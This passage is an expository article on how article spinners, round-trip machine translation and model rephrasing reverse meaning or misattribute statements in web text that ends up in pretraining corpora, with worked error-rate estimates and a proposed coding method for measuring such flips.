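# Meaning inversions in automatically paraphrased web text and their effect on pretraining data

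## What counts as a meaning inversion, and how rewritten text enters training data

A meaning inversion is a rewriting error that leaves a sentence readable but reverses its meaning or attributes a statement or act to the wrong party. Human editors occasionally make these errors, but software can make them in large numbers because many websites publish text that a program has reworded from another source. Some of those pages end up in the data used to train language models.

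### From web page to training corpus

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to predict each token in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. The sentences are not labeled as true or false, so the model is trained to predict an inverted claim in the same way as a correct one.

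Much of this text comes from the web. Common Crawl, which has published snapshots of websites since 2007, put 2.2 billion pages into its November 2026 archive. Developers often keep secret how they turn such an archive into a training corpus, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented their steps in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They extracted the main text from each page's code, removed adult sites with a blocklist, kept the pages that a classifier recognised as English, and applied rules against repetitive or malformed text. That left about 36 trillion tokens. They then removed near-duplicates by comparing fingerprints of every five-word run, targeting pages that were at least 75% similar and keeping one from each cluster. They did this separately for each of 96 snapshots, which left 20 trillion tokens, and further filters reduced the total to 15 trillion.

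*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives document counts for a similar process. The process started with 184.9 billion documents. Deleting exact copies left 41.4 billion, a blocklist left 39.1 billion, quality rules left 34.2 billion, and filtering by a model's score of the writing left 23.2 billion. More than half of the unique pages remained before the search for near-duplicates.

A reworded page has a fair chance of passing deduplication. If a program changes every fifth word, the copy shares no five-word run with its source, so comparing such runs will not match them. Li and colleagues add a comparison by meaning that can remove some reworded copies, but it measures similarity, and a sentence and its negation are similar in most respects.

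### Who rewrites web text, and why

Search spam is the oldest motive on this list. A site that ranks well earns advertising money, and rewording someone else's article costs less than writing one. Google's spam rules prohibit using synonym substitution or automated translation on scraped text. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a broader offence, "scaled content abuse", which covers mass-produced unoriginal pages whether people or programs make them. The older tools are the article spinner, which swaps words and phrases for listed synonyms, and round-trip translation, which translates a text into another language and back. Prompted language models now produce more fluent rewrites.

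Plagiarists use these tools to make a copy look original, and plagiarism can be hard to distinguish from cheaply produced news. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that bought legitimate news sites and ran them with AI, fake writers and plagiarism; its owners say the sites get 50 million page views a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has identified 3,006 AI content farms and estimates that the number grows by 300 to 500 a month. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone. Both counts cover sites with AI-generated text and don't show how much of that text was rewritten from existing articles rather than composed from a prompt.

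Corpus builders also openly rewrite web pages themselves, so inversions made by their models can enter training data without being crawled. Good crawlable text is limited, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways to get more training text by rephrasing it. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for mobile phones, calls the method standard practice. The model's developers took 83.93 billion tokens of text they had judged educationally weak and used another model, Qwen3-8B, to rewrite each document as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, which produced 73.33 billion tokens. Models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. Synthetic text is now a common part of training corpora, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026)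 lists it beside web crawls, code and PDF documents in a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens.

### Negation, polarity and attribution flips

Inversions come in three kinds. A negation flip drops, adds or misplaces a negation. A polarity flip replaces a word with one of opposite direction or sentiment. An attribution flip changes who said or did something, or who it happened to. The table shows each kind applied to the same invented sentence, along with two faults that are not inversions.

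| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Source | The regulator said the drug did not reduce deaths. |
| Negation flip | The regulator said the drug did reduce deaths. |
| Polarity flip | The regulator said the drug did not raise deaths. |
| Attribution flip | The manufacturer said the drug did not reduce deaths. |
| Gibberish | The controller expressed the sedate did not diminish passings. |
| Lost detail | The regulator commented on the drug. |

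A polarity flip can invert a sentence's meaning without contradicting it. If the drug had no effect on deaths, the source ("did not reduce deaths") and the rewrite ("did not raise deaths") are both true, so a coder who accepts only logical contradictions would miss this pair. It still counts as an inversion, because a finding that the treatment failed has become an assurance that it does no harm. Without the "not", the same swap would produce a contradiction, since the drug cannot have both reduced and raised deaths.

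Gibberish differs from a meaning inversion because a reader can see it. It is also a known problem for training. Penedo and colleagues warn that unnatural text can harm a model, possibly because people seldom use models on such text. An inverted sentence is natural English, so any harm it does must come from its content. Lost detail differs from an inversion because it leaves the reader knowing less without making them believe anything false.

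### Cue, scope and focus

Linguists divide a negation into a cue, a scope and a focus, and a rewriter can damage each of them separately. The cue is the word or affix that expresses the negation. In *SEM 2012 Shared Task* (Morante and Blanco, 2012), cues include single words ("never"), longer expressions ("by no means"), affixes ("im-", "-less") and split cues ("neither ... nor"). The scope is the part of the sentence that the cue affects. The focus is the part of the scope that the writer mainly means to deny.

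In the running example, the cue is "not" and its scope is "the drug did reduce deaths", which excludes "the regulator said". A rewriter might move the cue outside that scope and write "The regulator did not say the drug reduced deaths", in which case the regulator may have said nothing. This version is weaker than the source but doesn't contradict it, so it belongs with lost detail, although a count of moved negations would include it. Other scope errors do invert the meaning. If the source had added that the drug shortened hospital stays, a rewrite saying that the drug reduced deaths but did not shorten stays would reverse both findings.

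Errors involving the focus of negation are the hardest to see. Morante and Blanco give the sentence "The government didn't release the UFO files until 2008", which implies that the government did release them. Without "until 2008", the sentence denies the release, even though the negation cue and the verb are unchanged. This is a negation flip because the negation now falls on the release itself. Written text often leaves the focus unclear. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) points out that finding it usually takes spoken emphasis, as in "Your kids don't *hate* school", so even careful coders will disagree about some sentences.

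Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, collected real machine translation errors. One system rendered a Turkish warning not to run for office as "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty". In a Lithuanian news item, a lawyer who wanted a "not guilty" verdict reversed became a lawyer who wanted a conviction lifted. A third system, translating from Finnish, attached the negation to the wrong part of the sentence. Their German example is a mistranslation but not an inversion, because "no exchange of personal data" became no exchange of personnel, which leaves the negation where it was.

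Comparing the number of negation cues before and after a rewrite will miss some inversions and raise false alarms. Hossain and colleagues note that a translator can faithfully render the same Spanish sentence as "The thief was not worried until the police arrived" or, without "not", as "The thief only worried when the police arrived". Short cue lists also miss negations such as "unable", "without" and "no longer" if they include only "not" and "never". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) uses 214 cues, of which 167 are affixal, 36 are single words and 11 are longer expressions. Searching for prefixes produces false matches, because the "a-" is negative in "atypical" but not in "attention".

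### The WMT 2021 categories as a coding guide

Anyone who wants to count inversions needs written rules for coders, and a usable set exists. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on the same data. One task in 2021 was to detect critical errors, which Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, define as misleading changes of meaning that may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial consequences. They used five categories:

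- TOX: hate, violence or profanity appears, disappears or changes.
- SAF: the translation creates a risk to health or safety.
- NAM: a named entity, such as a person, organisation or place, is missing, wrong or unrecognisable.
- SEN: a negation appears or disappears, or the sentiment reverses.
- NUM: a number, date, time or unit is wrong or missing.

An error in any category can be a mistranslation, an invention or a deletion. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's instructions for the translators who marked the data, illustrates each category and shows what not to mark.

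SEN covers both negation flips and polarity flips, such as "Don't buy this product!" becoming "Do buy this product!" and "reverting my edits" becoming "bringing back my edits". Changes that preserve the main meaning are not errors, so "I never said this" may become "I did not say this", and "I still like you a lot" may lose its last two words. SEN also covers changes of certainty, such as replacing "possibly" with "with certainty". This is a serious distortion, particularly in medical or legal text, but it strengthens a claim rather than reversing it. A study of inversions should record such changes under a separate code, or its flip rate will include overstatement.

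NAM fits attribution flips less well. It catches "LG releases new smartphone" when LG becomes Samsung, and it catches the sudden arrival of Coldplay in a sentence about an unnamed "worst band". It also catches names that have turned into nonsense and names that have vanished, which are gibberish and lost detail. Meanwhile several kinds of attribution flip fall outside its wording:

- Parties without a proper name. "The regulator" and "the manufacturer" are common nouns, so the attribution flip in the running example is not a NAM error.
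- Exchanged roles. If "LG sued Samsung" becomes "Samsung sued LG", both names are intact.
- Pronouns. Specia in fact lists "We have just noticed this", for "Just noticed this", among the minor deviations that coders should ignore. In a comment thread that may be harmless, but in a witness statement it matters who noticed.
- Vanished speakers. "The drug did not reduce deaths", with no regulator, turns a reported opinion into the website's own assertion.

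The translators would not have recorded these under another category, because Specia and colleagues told them to ignore critical errors outside the five.

The procedure is worth copying with small changes. Three professional translators marked each sentence, and a sentence counted as critical if at least two of them found an error of any category in it. The organisers removed sentences whose source was unintelligible or whose translation had too many errors to mark. This suits a study of inversions, because an inversion has to be readable. But the final label records only whether a sentence has a critical error, and calculating a flip rate also requires the category. For English rewrites, coders could divide SEN into negation, polarity and certainty, and replace NAM with an attribution code that records who said, did or suffered what in each version. Their job would be easier than the translators'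 because both texts would be in one language.

### Why a flip rate needs a stated base

The rate at which a rewriter flips negations is higher when measured per negated sentence than per sentence, because most sentences contain no negation. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 9.6 to 20% of the source sentences in their translation test sets. At those frequencies, the rate per negated sentence is between five and just over ten times the rate per sentence. A rewriter that flips 2% of negated sentences would flip 0.4% of all sentences if 20% contain negation, and 0.19% if 9.6% do.

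The share also varies by genre. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran an automatic negation cue detector over several large English collections and found negation in 8.69% of Wikipedia sentences, 28.45% of sentences in books, and between 22.64% and 29.92% in reviews and conversations. A rewriter that mishandles negation at the same rate in both genres would therefore make more than three times as many of these errors per sentence on books as on Wikipedia. None of these collections is a web crawl, so applying one of their figures to a pretraining corpus is an assumption. The detector also makes mistakes, with a score of 0.92 where 1 is perfect.

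The share of documents with at least one flip can be much higher than the share of sentences flipped. In a hypothetical page of 30 sentences, where 15% contain a negation and 2% of those are flipped, the rate per sentence is 0.3%. If flips occur independently, the chance that the page has at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.003)³⁰, or about 8.6%. Real errors probably cluster, because a program that mishandles a phrase once tends to mishandle it again later on the page, so the same number of flips would fall on fewer pages.

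Negated sentences are the right base for an error rate only when the error flips a negation already in the source. A rewriter can add a "not" to any sentence, and polarity and attribution flips don't require a negation. For these errors, coders can use as the base either all sentences or only those where the error is possible, such as sentences that report what somebody said for attribution flips.

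## Counting flips made by article spinners

Nobody appears to have published a flip rate for article spinners, whatever the denominator, though they should be the easiest kind of rewriter to measure. A spinner mostly leaves the structure of a sentence alone, so a coder can put the two versions side by side and see every change. Researchers have described how the software works and how odd its output looks, and a few have printed spun passages beside the originals, including at least one clear inversion.

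### How a spinner rewrites a page

Spinning software first drew wide attention with ArticleBot, which started in 2004. Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning* (2018) puts the peak of spinning between mid-2005 and the end of 2010. A change to Google's ranking in February 2011 made spinning far less useful to search spammers, and students began using the tools. A later Plagiarism Today article, *Article Spinning*, describes a smaller comeback by 2020. Common Crawl's snapshots go back to 2007, so they cover part of the peak.

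Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014), in *DSpin*, studied The Best Spinner, which search spammers treated as the standard tool. They bought a copy for $77 and found that it downloads a dictionary of synonyms each time it starts. They decompiled the program and learned how to request and decrypt the file themselves. In August 2013 the dictionary held 750,114 synonyms in 92,386 lines, or about eight per line. Each line lists a word or phrase followed by its replacements. The tool's makers compile the list by hand and keep updating it, though 94% of the words stayed the same over 138 days.

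To spin an article, the program first marks it up in spintax, a format that puts a word and its alternatives in curly braces, separated by vertical bars. An invented spintax version of the running example would look like this:

`The {regulator|controller} {said|expressed} the {drug|sedate} did not {reduce|diminish} {deaths|passings}.`

The program then picks one option from each pair of braces. These five pairs give 32 versions of the sentence, including the original and the gibberish version from the earlier table. Zhang and colleagues found that a replacement isn't always the same part of speech as the word it replaces, which suggests that the program does little to check grammar, let alone meaning.

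Users choose how many words the program tries to replace, from one in four up to every word. The manual recommends at least one in four, because popular duplicate checkers compare runs of four or more words. Users can also limit the number of synonyms per word and remove the original word from the options. Zhang and colleagues tested these settings by spinning a 482-word article about mobile advertising five times at each setting. The table gives the average share of words that stayed the same.

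| The program tries to replace | Up to 3 synonyms | Up to 10 synonyms | Up to 3 synonyms, original word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth word | 84% | 79% | 78% |
| Every third word | 79% | 73% | 70% |
| Every second word | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Every word | 49% | 37% | 35% |

When set to replace one word in three, the program changed 30% of the text with the original word removed from the options and 21% with it left in. Chance would produce about the same gap, since if a set holds three synonyms and the original, a random pick will keep the original one time in four.

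### How a swap can reverse a sentence

The best-known spinner error is the headline of a September 2023 MSN obituary, which called the basketball player Brandon Hunter "useless at 42". Most of the article below it is gibberish, in which Hunter played 67 "video games" and once scored 17 "factors". Charles Seife, in Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, traced the text to an article headlined "Brandon Hunter dead at 42". He concluded that an article spinner had probably swapped the words, though MSN declined to answer questions. "Useless" can replace "dead" when describing a battery, but not a person. Because the words aren't opposites, a strict coder might not count the headline as an inversion. But it turns a respectful notice into an insult, which the WMT category for reversed sentiment would probably cover.

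A replacement that fits the wrong sense of a word usually produces gibberish of this sort, but it inverts the sentence when the result happens to read well. Reagle and Gaur printed such a case in *Spinning words as disguise* without remarking on it. To test whether researchers could use spinners to disguise quotations from social media, they ran ten short passages through two commercial tools, Spin Rewriter and WordAi. One passage contained the reproach "you should have made your opinion known on the first night", which implies that the person kept quiet. Spin Rewriter, set to "only use synonyms that are definitely correct", replaced "should" with "must". Both words can express obligation, but "you must have made your viewpoint known" would normally mean that the person did speak up. The same swap would invert the running example if the regulator had said that the drug "should have reduced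 deaths".

Meaning can also drift over several steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that in The Best Spinner's dictionary, a synonym of a synonym need not be a synonym of the first word. The program has an option to spin its own output, which can move a word two steps from the original. A spammer who copies a spun page and spins it again would get the same effect. In the running example, "reduce" might become "ease", as in easing pain, and "ease" might then become "facilitate". "The drug did not facilitate deaths" would be the same kind of polarity flip as "did not raise deaths". This chain is invented, and it is an inference that real inversions arise this way.

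The program can also go wrong on negative expressions of several words, because a word inside the expression may have its own dictionary entry. Seife's Scientific American article quotes an MSN business story in which a carmaker's pay offer "fell far in need of" the union's demands. The original almost certainly had "fell far short of", and the program replaced "short of" as if it meant "lacking". The result there is gibberish, but the same kind of replacement could invert a meaning, although this is inferred and not observed. If a source said that a drug "did little to reduce deaths", replacing "little" with "a bit" would credit the drug with a small success.

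Some spinters may take their synonyms from word vectors instead of a handmade dictionary. A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. "Reduce" and "raise" can have similar vectors because both appear near words like "taxes", "prices" and "speeds". A program that treated words with similar vectors as synonyms would sometimes swap in an antonym, turning "the drug did not reduce deaths" into "the drug did not raise deaths". This too is an inference, and it can't apply to The Best Spinner, whose list is handmade. Other tools are harder to judge. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, found no information about the technology behind Spinbot, a free spinner whose engine also runs several other sites.

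Replaced names can cause attribution flips, and there are documented cases. Rogerson and McCarthy (2017), in *Using Internet based paraphrasing tools*, put three bibliographic references through a free tool, which changed the author Crisp to "Fresh". A reader has no reason to doubt that surname, so the error credits the work to the wrong person. The MSN story about the pay offer turned General Motors into "Normal Motors", which a reader would notice. Reporting verbs change too. Boing Boing's *MSN declared former NBA star Brandon Hunter useless at 42* (2023) quotes a line in which Hunter's death was "introduced by" a college coach, evidently in place of "announced by". In the running example, a spinner might replace "regulator" with "manager", which reads well but moves the verdict from a public authority to somebody who may work for the manufacturer.

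Article spinners seem fairly unlikely to change the word "not". BioMed Central's *Free Internet based paraphrasing tools*, a summary of Rogerson and McCarthy's study, notes that the tools leave basic words such as "to", "the" and "and" alone. "Not" isn't on that list, but the passages that Reagle and Gaur printed also suggest that it survives. Five of the ten contain a negation such as "won't" or "no choice", and both tools kept all five. Ten survivals out of ten are still compatible with a flip rate as high as 31%. However, Zhang and colleagues found that only about 6% of the words on an average page were missing from The Best Spinner's dictionary, so it must have entries for many function words. If "not" usually survives, most inversions by spinners will be polarity and attribution flips, and a rate per negated sentence would miss most of them.

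### What studies of spinner output have counted

Rogerson and McCarthy ran a 153-word paragraph of their own through the first two tools they found on Google. One kept 77 of the original words (50%) and the other kept 46 (30%). Both changed much more than The Best Spinner does at one word in three. The first tool turned "plagiarism" into "copyright infringement", while the second turned it into "counterfeit" and turned "can have" into "camwood". Rogerson and McCarthy counted matching words but did not record whether each sentence still made the same claim.

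*Paraphrasing tools, language translation tools and plagiarism* (Prentice and Kinden, 2018) examines how these tools change medical terms. Prentice and Kinden had noticed contorted English in nearly 10% of the work submitted for a first-year health sciences assignment, so they put the assigned case study through six free paraphrasing tools. The tools produced 73 substitutes for 21 standard terms, while translating the text into another language and back with Google Translate produced seven. In the students' essays, a hospital became a "mending office", and a scan took pictures from various "Blessed Messengers" because the original student had misspelled "angles" as "angels". Prentice and Kinden counted substitute terms, but their examples also show why counting inversions requires the source text. One student's sentence, which they altered slightly to protect the student, described a situation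 that can "give resistance". This is a polarity flip if the original word was "tolerance", but readers can't determine that from the essay alone.

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov coined "tortured phrase" for an odd expression that replaces an established term, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence or "haze figuring" for cloud computing. When they fed the correct terms to Spinbot, it produced the same tortured phrases. According to *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), most tortured phrases come from paper mills, companies that sell fake research papers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that a detector has flagged more than 18,000 articles containing at least five tortured phrases each. None of the phrases that Cabanac and colleagues list reverses the meaning of the term it replaces, but this is weak evidence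 that inversions are rare, because they searched only for wording that looks wrong.

They also print some rewritten passages beside their sources. One abstract reported that sorting tweets by business sector was "more successful" than sorting tweets in general, and the rewritten version calls the method "moderately effective", which loses the comparison without reversing it. In another passage, the abbreviation CNN, for convolutional neural network, became Cable News Network. Language Log's *Tortured phrases* (2022) includes a longer pair found by Magazinov, with six sentences on how people walk from a paper on wearable sensors beside the version in a book chapter. The spinner turned "displacement" into "removal" and "quality of life" into "personal satisfaction", but it didn't reverse the meaning of any sentence. The passage contains no "not" or "no", so it can't show whether the spinner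 preserves those words.

A commenter on the same page, who had worked with text scraped from the web in 2013, remembered a spinner that replaced "one" with "a single". In pages about pregnancy, "one mother" became "a single mother". The new phrase is false, though not the opposite of the original, and it is readable, so a screen for strange wording would pass it.

Newer paraphrasing tools leave fewer visible traces. Leong (2025), in *Using automated paraphrasing tools*, ran 50 abstracts from the journal *Nature* through QuillBot, Jasper and Microsoft's Copilot. The 150 paraphrases were generally coherent, and the only odd expression he noticed was "cancer beginning studies" for "cancer initiation studies". Leong counted types of clause, so he didn't measure how many paraphrases changed the meaning. Jasper may have changed it in one of his examples of sentence structure, where it paraphrased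 a statement that mice tolerated a compound well as "considerable tolerance in mouse models". A pharmacologist could take this to mean that the drug's effect wore off.

Leong did find a problem with attribution, because only four of the 150 paraphrases replaced the authors' "we" with something like "the researchers". In the others, "we found" credits the discovery to the wrong people if somebody else publishes the paraphrase. This attribution flip comes from a word the tool left unchanged, so a coder who checks only replaced words would miss it.

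### How to measure a spinner's flip rate

Material for a proper count already exists. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, used SpinBot to rewrite all 4,012 featured articles on English Wikipedia, those that the site's editors rate most highly, and released the originals and the spun versions. They made further test sets from research papers and student theses. For these they also used a second tool, SpinnerChief, which they set to try every fourth word and then every second word. Their aim was to train classifiers to recognise spun text, but the data would also support a study of inversions along these lines:

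1. **Sample.** Draw 1,000 sentences with a negation in the source, each from a different article, and another 1,000 from all sentences. A single random sample won't do for negation flips. At the 8.69% that Hossain and colleagues found for Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences would include only about 87 with a negation. Taking one sentence per article keeps a single badly spun page from dominating the result.
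2. **Align.** Match each spun sentence to its source by its position and by the words that survived. The released paragraphs don't pair off one to one, since there are 98,282 originals and 102,485 spun versions, so this step needs checking by hand.
3. **Code.** Two annotators work separately. Each first reads the spun sentence alone and records whether it is readable, because knowing the source makes gibberish easier to understand. They then read the source and choose a code: negation flip, polarity flip, attribution flip, change of certainty, lost detail, gibberish or faithful. A third person settles disagreements.
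4. **Check agreement.** Report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, for each kind of flip.
5. **Report the rate with an interval.** Give flips per negated sentence and per sentence, and repeat both for readable sentences only. State the tool, its settings and the date.

The correction in step 4 matters because inversions are probably rare. Suppose each annotator marks 20 of 1,000 sentences as negation flips and they agree on 12 of them. They give the same answer on 984 sentences, or 98.4%, but two people who each marked 2% of the sentences at random would agree on 96.08% on average. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.984 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.59. This is only moderate agreement, and the coding guide would need work before anyone relied on the rate.

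A sample of this size gives a usable but imprecise estimate. If the annotators settled on 20 negation flips in 1,000 negated sentences, the rate would be 2%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. If they found none, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. The result would also apply only to the tool and settings tested. Even the same tool can give different output from run to run. When Cabanac and colleagues gave Spinbot the proverb about the road to hell several times, it returned four different rewrites and once left the sentence unchanged.

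### How many spun articles might contain an inversion

Until somebody makes that count, only a worked example is possible. Zhang and colleagues spun a 482-word article with the program set to one word in three and up to three synonyms. It replaced 21% of the words, or about 101. If each was a separate substitution and 0.5% of substitutions invert the meaning of their sentence, the chance that such an article has at least one inversion is 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰¹, or about 40%.

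The 0.5% inversion rate is a guess, unlike the 21% replacement rate, which was measured. At an inversion rate of 0.1%, the share of articles with an inversion falls to 10%, and at 1% it rises to 64%. Heavier spinning also raises the share. If the program tries every second word and has up to ten synonyms to choose from, it replaces 37% of the text, and 59% of articles contain an inversion at the assumed 0.5% rate. Two simplifications push the estimate up. It counts each replaced word as a separate substitution, although the program sometimes replaces a whole phrase at once, and it treats errors as independent, although they tend to cluster.

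The passages from Reagle and Gaur are the only rough check on the guess. Spin Rewriter made about 48 substitutions in its ten passages, and one of them, "must" for "should", inverted the meaning. That is a rate of 2%, but with a single case the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 11%, and even that assumes the passages were a random sample, which they were not. For the 482-word article, that interval means that anywhere from 5% to practically all of the spun copies would contain an inversion.

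## Counting flips made by round-trip translation

The evidence on round-trip translation is better than that on article spinners because several teams have checked by hand how machine translation handles negation. But they checked single translations, such as English to German, while a website that rewords an article this way translates it into another language and back. Estimating the round-trip error rate therefore requires combining the rates for the two translations, and the result varies with the intermediate language and the age of the translation system.

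### What one translation does to a negation

Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed count, in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained their own neural translation systems on public data from 2017, using 5.9 million pairs of matching sentences for English and German and 24.7 million for English and Chinese. The hand count covers only their Transformer systems, which use the network design behind most current language models and handled negation better than two older designs.

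For German, they drew 250 random sentences with a negation in each direction. For Chinese, they used a bilingual collection in which annotators had already marked each negation's cue, its scope and the "event", meaning the word that the cue directly negates. They then sorted the translation of each negation into one of five categories:

- Correct: the cue comes through as a cue, attached to the right words.
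- Rephrased: the meaning survives without a cue. A Chinese phrase for "spare no expense" became "able to spend enough money".
- Reordered: the cue attaches to the wrong words. A phrase about not meeting for a week became "no one could meet for a week".
- Incorrect: the cue survives, but the event is wrong or the meaning is reversed. Going into Chinese, "spare no expense" became a phrase about not spending money.
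- Dropped: the cue disappears. A Chinese sentence saying that Murillo "unhappily" heard something became one in which he "fortunately" knew it.

| Outcome | English to German | German to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 258 (92.8%) | 232 (92.8%) | 393 (90.0%) | 451 (80.1%) |
| Rephrased | 8 (2.9%) | 5 (2.0%) | 15 (3.4%) | 65 (11.6%) |
| Reordered | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.8%) | 3 (0.7%) | 3 (0.5%) |
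| Incorrect | 3 (1.1%) | 11 (4.4%) | 10 (2.3%) | 21 (3.7%) |
| Dropped | 7 (2.5%) | 0 (0.0%) | 16 (3.7%) | 23 (4.1%) |
| Accuracy (correct or rephrased) | 95.7% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 91.7% |

The samples are small. Translation into German produced 12 errors among 278 English negations, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 2.5% to 7.4% for the error rate.

A simple count of negation words would do badly on the Chinese-to-English column. It would wrongly flag the 65 rephrased negations, which outnumber the 47 real errors, and it would miss most of the 21 incorrect negations because their negation cues are still present.

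### Why "not" disappears more often than it appears

Dropping the cue was the most common error in three of the four directions. In the fourth, German to English, no cue was dropped and most errors involved a mistranslated event. Across all four directions, 46 of the 101 errors were dropped cues and 45 were mistranslated events.

Some of the dropped cues were inside Chinese idioms, such as one that literally means "groaning without being ill". Tang and colleagues suspected that the system treated the idiom as a single unit, so they split such phrases into separate characters and translated them again. This recovered the "without" in that idiom, but the system still dropped the second "not" from a phrase meaning "not tall, not short".

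Another possible explanation is the training data. In 16.8% of the Chinese and English pairs, the Chinese sentence contained a negation word and the English one didn't, while the reverse was true of only 0.6%. A system trained on these pairs may learn to leave Chinese negations out of the English without adding the paraphrase that made the omission harmless. The percentages are rough, since Tang and colleagues used a short word list and found that it misclassified 30 of 100 pairs they checked. For example, the Chinese name for South Africa contains a character that can mean "not". The explanation is also weaker for translation into Chinese, because only about 5% of the English sentences with a negation word had a Chinese partner without one.

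Tang and colleagues also examined whether cues are dropped because too little information about them reaches the part of the network that writes the translation. They found that about as much information flowed from dropped cues as from translated ones, so the system apparently receives the information but doesn't use it.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the system is more prone to dropping negations or adding them. They took correct Chinese translations of English sentences and made a false version of each, either by deleting a negation (2,005 cases) or by inserting one (3,062 cases), then checked whether the system gave the correct version a higher probability. It did so in 99.0% of the cases with an inserted negation, but in only 92.1% of those with a deleted one. The English-to-German systems also did worse on deletions.

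A likely reason is that an added "not" matches nothing in the source, while a translation that drops "not" still matches every other word. Most sentences in the training data are also affirmative, which would favour the version without a negation. Both points are inferences from how these systems work.

A system may prefer a false translation without producing one, but affirmative sentences are so much more common than negated ones that even a low rate of inserted negations could create many false denials. An older count suggests that insertions are rare. In *Translating Negation*, Fancellu and Webber checked 500 sentences that a system had translated from Chinese to English, half from news and half from TED talks. The system had deleted 11 negation cues and inserted one. Translation errors therefore tend to turn denials into assertions, so a finding that a drug did not reduce deaths is more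 likely to be reversed than a finding that it did.

### From one translation to a round trip

If errors in the two halves are independent, the share of negations that survive a round trip is the product of the two accuracies. Through German, that is 0.957 × 0.948, or 90.7%, so the trip damages about 9.3% of negations. Through Chinese, it is 0.934 × 0.917, or 85.6%, so the trip damages about 14.4%. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 9.6 to 20% of sentences in translation test sets. At those rates, a round trip would damage negations in between 0.9 and 2.9% of all sentences. A page of 30 sentences, 15% of them negated, would have about a 34% chance of at least one damaged negation through German and 48% through Chinese.

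These figures count all translation errors, including some that are not inversions. Dropping a cue usually reverses the sentence's meaning, but an "incorrect" translation may only replace the event with something unrelated. The next table repeats the calculation with narrower definitions and a different assumption about how errors overlap.

| What counts as damage | Through German | Through Chinese |
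|---|---|---|
| Any error, halves independent | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| Any error, greatest possible overlap | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Dropped or incorrect, halves independent | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| Dropped only, halves independent | 2.5% | 7.6% |

The second row assumes that every sentence that fails in the more accurate direction also fails in the other, so the round trip's error rate is no higher than that of the less accurate direction alone. Errors could also cancel, but only if the return translation inserted a "not" where the first translation had dropped one, and insertions are rare. The flip rate for negations is therefore probably between the last two rows, or roughly 3 to 8% through German and 8 to 13% through Chinese. That is between 0.2% and 2.7% of all sentences.

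Tang and colleagues measured the return direction on Chinese and German written by people, but the return half of a round trip starts from machine output. Chinese machine-translated from English probably contains fewer of the idioms in which negations disappear, which would make 14.4% too high. But it may also contain clumsy sentences that are harder to translate back. Finding out which effect is larger would require running real round trips and coding the results.

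### How the middle language changes the rate

Hossain and colleagues covered more languages in less detail. They studied systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 WMT translation tasks, in 17 translation directions, and described four types of error: the negation disappears, the meaning reverses, the negation applies to the wrong part of the sentence, or the negated word is mistranslated. They did not count the four types separately. They also compared human assessors' scores for sentences with and without negation in all 17 directions. A few directions appeared in both years, which made 20 comparisons, and the best system scored lower on negated sentences in 12 of them.

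For five languages, they also checked by hand whether the translation into English got the negation badly wrong.

| Translated into English from | Negated sentences checked | Share with a negation error |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | 164 | 11.0% |
| Russian | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | 185 | 2.7% |

The German figure is higher than the 5.2% that Tang and colleagues found, but chance could explain the difference in samples of this size.

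Hossain and colleagues attribute much of the variation to grammar. Turkish negates a verb with a short affix between the stem and the endings for tense and person. In "unutmadım" ("I did not forget"), the affix is "ma", and its form changes with its surroundings. Finnish uses a separate negative verb that is easy to recognise, and 175 of the 185 Finnish sentences had at least one obvious cue. In German, only one of 46 sentences with the article "kein" ("no") led to an error, while "nicht" ("not") attached to a verb caused more trouble than any other cue.

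If these rates carry over, a site that sends its text through Turkish would damage about one negated sentence in six on the return translation alone. Hossain and colleagues remark that outright contradictions between the system's translation and the human one were rare, so most of that damage may not be inversion. This is a reason to prefer the lower end of the ranges calculated from Tang and colleagues' data.

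Whoever picks the translation system may not notice the problem either. Hossain and colleagues compared human scores with three standard automatic measures, which score a translation by its overlap with a human version. For most languages, the two agreed less on negated sentences. A missing "not" changes one word out of perhaps twenty, so it lowers the automatic score only slightly.

### What the WMT 2021 error shares can and cannot tell

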